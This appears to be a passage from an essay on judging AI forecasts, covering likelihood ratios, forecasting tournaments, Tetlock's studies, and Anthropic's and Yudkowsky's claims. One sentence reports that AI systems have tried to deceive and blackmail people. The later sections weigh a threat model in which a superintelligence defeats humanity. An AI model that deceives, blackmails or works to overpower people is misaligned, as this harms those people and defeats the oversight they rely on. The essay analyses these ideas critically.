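An AI winning gold also shifts the odds more than the absence of a win would have. If no AI had won gold by the end of 2025, the two-view odds would have changed by a factor of 0.914/0.977 = 0.94, and the probability of the fast view would have dropped from 20% to 19%, too little to fairly count as a refutation.

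### Results that change nothing

Suppose two people both give a 70% chance that an AI will score 90% on a new science benchmark next year. One thinks a model that can do this is close to doing research, while the other thinks the benchmark mostly tests exam skills. Both views give the same probability of success, so neither success nor failure changes the odds between them. This may partly explain why people with short and long timelines scored about the same in the AI Digest's 2025 survey.

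These two people need a question on which they disagree, such as whether a leading company will let AI run research projects without a person checking the results. Suppose the fast view gives this 40% and the slow view 10%. For someone who starts at 20% on the fast view, the three questions compare as follows:

| Question | Fast view if yes | Fast view if no | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
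| New benchmark (70% on both views) | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Olympiad gold (8.6% and 2.3%) | 48% | 19% | 2 points |
| Unchecked research (40% and 10%) | 50% | 14% | 10 points |

The average weights each shift by its probability. Before the result was known, the Olympiad was a poor question for settling this dispute, because the answer would probably be "no" and people would learn little from it.

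The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI to look for better questions, ones resolving by 2030 with the largest expected effect on their beliefs. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. In odds, 20% is about 208 times as high as 0.12%, so a skeptic would need roughly four independent results, each as strong a piece of evidence as the Olympiad gold in the two-view example, to reach the concerned group's starting point.

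### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

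Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened on the four AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

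Multiplying the four ratios would be a mistake, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. The product is about 65, which would raise the probability of the fast view from 20% to 94%. Treating the results as a single piece of evidence, with a typical ratio of 2.8, would raise it to 41%.

The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

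Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, simple algorithms that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend did better than the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

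The tournament was also meant to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Given this result, neither alarmed nor relaxed forecasters can say that the people with the best short-run records agree with them. The result doesn't show that all estimates of long-run risk are equally good. The study could compare short-run accuracy only with people's beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet tell which of those beliefs are right.

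The result is also too imprecise to rule out a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which pushes correlations toward zero. Most of the questions were unrelated to AI, and the participants had all been selected for skill or knowledge. The finding therefore gives no reason to trust the long-run views of someone who forecasts badly.

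More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91 ≈ 1.09.

### Whether skill lasts

A forecaster's record on AI questions is probably a better guide to their long-run AI forecasts than their record across all topics. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, the experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

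*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Experts on nuclear proliferation beat well-educated non-experts at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of doing so, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise didn't help in predicting changes to national borders, and accuracy declined faster with time than it did for proliferation.

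So skill lasted on the topic where experts had an edge from the start. That is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but the evidence comes from two topics, both of which move much more slowly than AI. The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

Their figures for nuclear war show how little a good record may say about a rare catastrophe. In 1997, a few dozen forecasters gave these average probabilities:

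| Nuclear war within | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so the experts have the better scores. But the two groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear war for the whole century, so knowing which group is better barely changes the estimate for that period. A war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the experts a worse average Brier score (0.85) than the others (0.73).

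A judge can at least check whether the long-run forecasts are consistent with the short-run ones. If the risk is f in each period, the risk over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. The experts' 5% per decade implies 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% over a century, the figure they gave. The non-experts' 13% per decade would imply about 75%, far above their 42%. They may have expected the danger to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues found that people often don't raise their estimates enough for longer periods.

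Years without an AI catastrophe are equally weak evidence about the risk of one. If the concerned group's 20% probability of catastrophe by 2100 is spread evenly over the years from 2022, ten years without one would lower the odds that the group's view is right by only about 3%.

### Working back from "powerful AI"

A judge can begin evaluating a broad claim before it resolves by working out what would have to happen first. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this in late 2025 for Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and available in millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed.

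It was hard to tell how confident Anthropic was. In a blog post, the company "expected" powerful AI by then. In its formal submission to the US government, it said powerful AI "could" emerge by then, and Amodei wrote in his original essay that it might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed Anthropic gave the forecast a probability of about 50%, and gave it 6% himself.

He then replaced the description with three abilities:

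- automating AI research and development, fully or almost fully
- automating the remote part of scientific research at any given company or lab, in most relevant fields
- automating the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

If AI clearly has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt thinks AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

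Failure alone would be fairly weak evidence about whose general view of AI is better. If Anthropic meant a 50% chance of success, someone who began equally inclined toward Anthropic's view and Greenblatt's would multiply the odds on Greenblatt's by 0.94/0.50 = 1.9 and end up 65% confident in it. If Anthropic meant 25%, they would end up at only 56%. Success would be much stronger evidence, raising their confidence in Anthropic's view to 89% if Anthropic meant 50%.

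Greenblatt therefore looked for earlier signs. Anthropic had published few, apart from Amodei's predictions that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025 and essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had failed, though the case was complicated. He also disliked the measure, because AI can write most of the code without making programmers much faster.

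He instead borrowed the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, in which AI of this kind appears around September 2027. He judged that reality in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. That left 27 months of the scenario to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each step had to take roughly 60% as long.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
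|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

These are Greenblatt's steps, and Anthropic never endorsed them. They also depend on progress being fairly smooth, so a sudden breakthrough could still make the forecast come true after several missed steps.

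As of early December 2026, the forecast is still open but looks behind this schedule. Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon on a company's own engineering tasks was about half of METR's figure. By that estimate, METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February would correspond to 6 hours on those tasks, close to the March step. The June step would need about 160 hours on METR's scale, which is more than METR's tasks can reliably measure, so this indicator is a poor check on that step.

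Evidence from real work is less favorable. At OpenAI in October, agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The schedule, however, had AI doing most day-long engineering tasks in March. Research may be harder than engineering, and OpenAI is a different company, but the gap is large. Epoch AI's finding that no public model met its standard for employees also fits badly with full automation of engineering by December.

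The evidence on speed looks better for Anthropic. Greenblatt guessed that making engineers ten times faster might make overall AI progress only about 1.7 times as fast. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Both numbers are rough, but if they are right, the company has already passed the speed-up that the schedule required in September.

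Greenblatt's expectations for 2026 were too low. He expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of the year, and by Todd's account it did so in April. He also expected AI companies to have about $100 billion in annualized revenue by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic passed that total by July 2026. He had written that if progress fell between his forecast and the schedule, he would move toward shorter timelines and Anthropic should probably move toward longer ones. That seems right, and because he wrote it in advance, neither side can easily claim to have been entirely right.

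### Hard calls and easy calls

Some broad claims have no date to work back from. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. They refuse to say when this will happen. They call the date and the route "hard calls" and the final outcome an "easy call".

The book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, gives the example of Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but couldn't have told the US government, when he warned it about atomic weapons in 1939, that the first one would be ready in six years. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares runs, similarly argues that scientists have been better at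 judging whether a technology is feasible than at predicting when it will arrive. Evidence on past futurists supports this, since they judged feasibility fairly well but were often too optimistic about dates.

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's example of an ice cube that falls into a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later, but the ice will certainly melt. The prediction is easy because melting 20 grams of ice takes about 6,700 joules, and cooling 200 grams of water from 80°C to freezing point releases about 67,000 joules, ten times as much, so every plausible path ends with the ice melted. If the water starts at 5°C, it can supply only 4,200 joules, and without heat from the room some of the ice will remain. Such a prediction is easy only when we know the law involved and have a wide margin.

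An outcome can therefore be easy to predict even if every detail is hard to predict, but leaving out the details doesn't make a prediction easy. Some predictions about AI do seem to have a wide margin. A strong chess program will beat nearly any human, although nobody can predict its moves. Similarly, a superintelligence could probably defeat humanity because it would have many possible routes and need only one to work. If it had ten independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, there would be an 89% chance that at least one worked.

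The book's main conclusion needs several other things to be true as well. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* picks out the premises, four of which bear on the outcome:

- A superintelligence could destroy humanity.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect.
- Every existing plan to prevent this will fail.
- Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals of its own.

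If each premise is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 66%. For the conclusion to reach 95%, each premise would have to be about 98.7% likely. The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, but is unsure whether people could shape its goals and thinks the book hardly argues for the premise about long-term goals. Quirk also doubts that a superintelligence would certainly attack people. Both still want nobody to build one. That is consistent with their doubts, because a risk can be far too high to accept even when the outcome isn't easy to predict.

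Even the claim that a prediction is broad can depend on how someone counts the possibilities. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky considered how long an AI's rapid self-improvement would take, and suggested less than a week or more than a century. He reasoned that the range in between covers only a small part of a logarithmic scale, about four of the roughly 61 powers of ten between the shortest meaningful time in physics and the age of the universe, or 7%. Someone who started from how long past technologies took to develop would put most of the probability inside that range. Yudkowsky called the logarithmic version of the argument naive, and its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of scale.

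### Do undated claims escape scoring?

Critics object that a forecaster who never gives a date can never be proved wrong. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that there is too little evidence for a date, so naming one would mean pretending to know. That is a good argument against naming a single year, but not against giving a wide probability distribution. Someone who knows very little could give superintelligence 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 and 15% for "never", and a judge could score those numbers.

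The forecasting record that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites is a weaker argument for refusing. The book's website cites Metaculus forecasters, who moved their forecast for the arrival of general AI from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. But the median was still around 2033 in early 2026, assuming the question was the same, so the forecast did not keep getting earlier every year. The site also gives the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold but omits the experts' 8.6%.

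The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is even harder to score than a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The claim never resolves if nobody builds one, and nobody would be left to record the result if it proved right. It could only be scored if somebody built one and humanity survived, which would show it was wrong. Evidence therefore has to come from earlier results that were more likely on this view than on others. AI systems have already tried to deceive and blackmail people, and the book treats such incidents as warnings. But someone who thinks AI is unruly but fixable would also have expected these incidents, so they may shift the odds less than either side thinks. A more useful prediction would be about something the two sides disagree on, such as whether a particular safety method will keep working as models become more capable.

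### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

With so few results to go on, people often fall back on how far to trust the forecaster. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions:

- In 1999 he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default.
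- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a small team with little computing power having a few key insights, after which its AI would rewrite itself and take off suddenly. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since turned out to be central.

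The post admits that it selected unfavorable examples and that a full review of Yudkowsky's record would look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. In a later reflection, the post's author wrote that its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky needed to be either defended more fully or dropped. Yudkowsky's supporters stress that he warned about AI when almost nobody took the danger seriously. He deserves credit for that, but it shows more about his choice of problem than about his calibration.

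All three misses concerned dates or routes, which are hard calls, so they don't refute the claim that he can recognize easy ones. His refusal to give dates now could be something he learned from those misses. But they show that he used to make hard calls with too much confidence, which is a reason to check whether the calls he now considers easy really are.

His successes can't settle that either. Quirk's list of easy calls from the book mixes safe ones, such as that your next lottery ticket won't win, with disputed ones about superintelligence. It also includes one that failed, since a flight attendant, Vesna Vulović, survived a 1972 plane crash that should have killed her. A judge would need about 300 correct calls in a row, all about as difficult as the claim in question, to show that someone's easy calls are right at least 99% of the time. Nobody has such a record on AI, so near-certainty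 has to rest on the argument itself.

### When a broader claim is a retreat

In the 1990s, Tetlock asked experts on world politics about their predictions after the outcomes were known. Many who had been wrong barely changed their minds. Some had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian, and pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to last, and said it would have lasted without de Klerk and Mandela.

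Tetlock found five defenses of this kind. All of them are sometimes valid, so the useful question is what the forecaster had said beforehand.

| Defense | How it might sound for AI | What the forecaster should have stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "Companies slowed down" | The condition and how a judge would check it |
| Something unexpected intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | A probability that allowed for such shocks |
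| It almost happened | "AI nearly automated research" | What would count as "nearly" |
| Only the timing was off | "It will come in 2030 instead" | Probabilities for later years |
| The subject is too unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast AI" | Low confidence from the start |

The experts who had been most confident used these defenses most. Those who relied on them heavily tended not to lower their confidence, while those who didn't use them lowered theirs. People were also inconsistent about near misses, accepting "it almost happened" when it helped their own forecast and rejecting it when it counted against their theory.

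A judge can avoid this inconsistency by applying the same near miss to everyone. Tetlock and colleagues did this when they rescored their nuclear forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb. The experts' advantage grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, and it shrank to 0.36 when the researchers imagined a wider arms race in the Middle East. The experts' success didn't depend much on those close calls, but an imagined nuclear war did reverse their lead on that question.

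"Only the timing was off" is the easiest defense to check with numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI 50% by mid-2027 and 85% by the end of 2032. If it hasn't arrived by mid-2027, the probability that it arrives by the end of 2032 should fall to

(0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an AI milestone arrives by an early date and an 85% chance that it arrives by 2032. If the early date passes without the milestone, the 2032 forecast still counts because the forecaster published it beforehand, but its probability should fall to 70% (35/50). The forecaster would need new evidence to keep saying 85%. A forecaster who had published only the 50% forecast can still predict 2032, but a judge should score that as a new forecast from the day it appears.

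Besides giving a date of 2010, Yudkowsky's 1999 essay claimed that civilization would eventually either create superintelligence or destroy itself. He can fairly separate this claim from the failed date because he made both in the same essay. But the undated claim gets no credit yet, because almost any history so far would have been compatible with it.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend that opposing camps agree in advance on how much each result should change their minds, with their reputations at stake. Greenblatt did part of this by publishing how he planned to update his views. Anthropic has published no such plan, so it could later blame a missed forecast on the delay to its next model. If that delay turns out to be only six weeks, a generous judge could move the deadline from the start of July 2027 to the middle of August, but no further.
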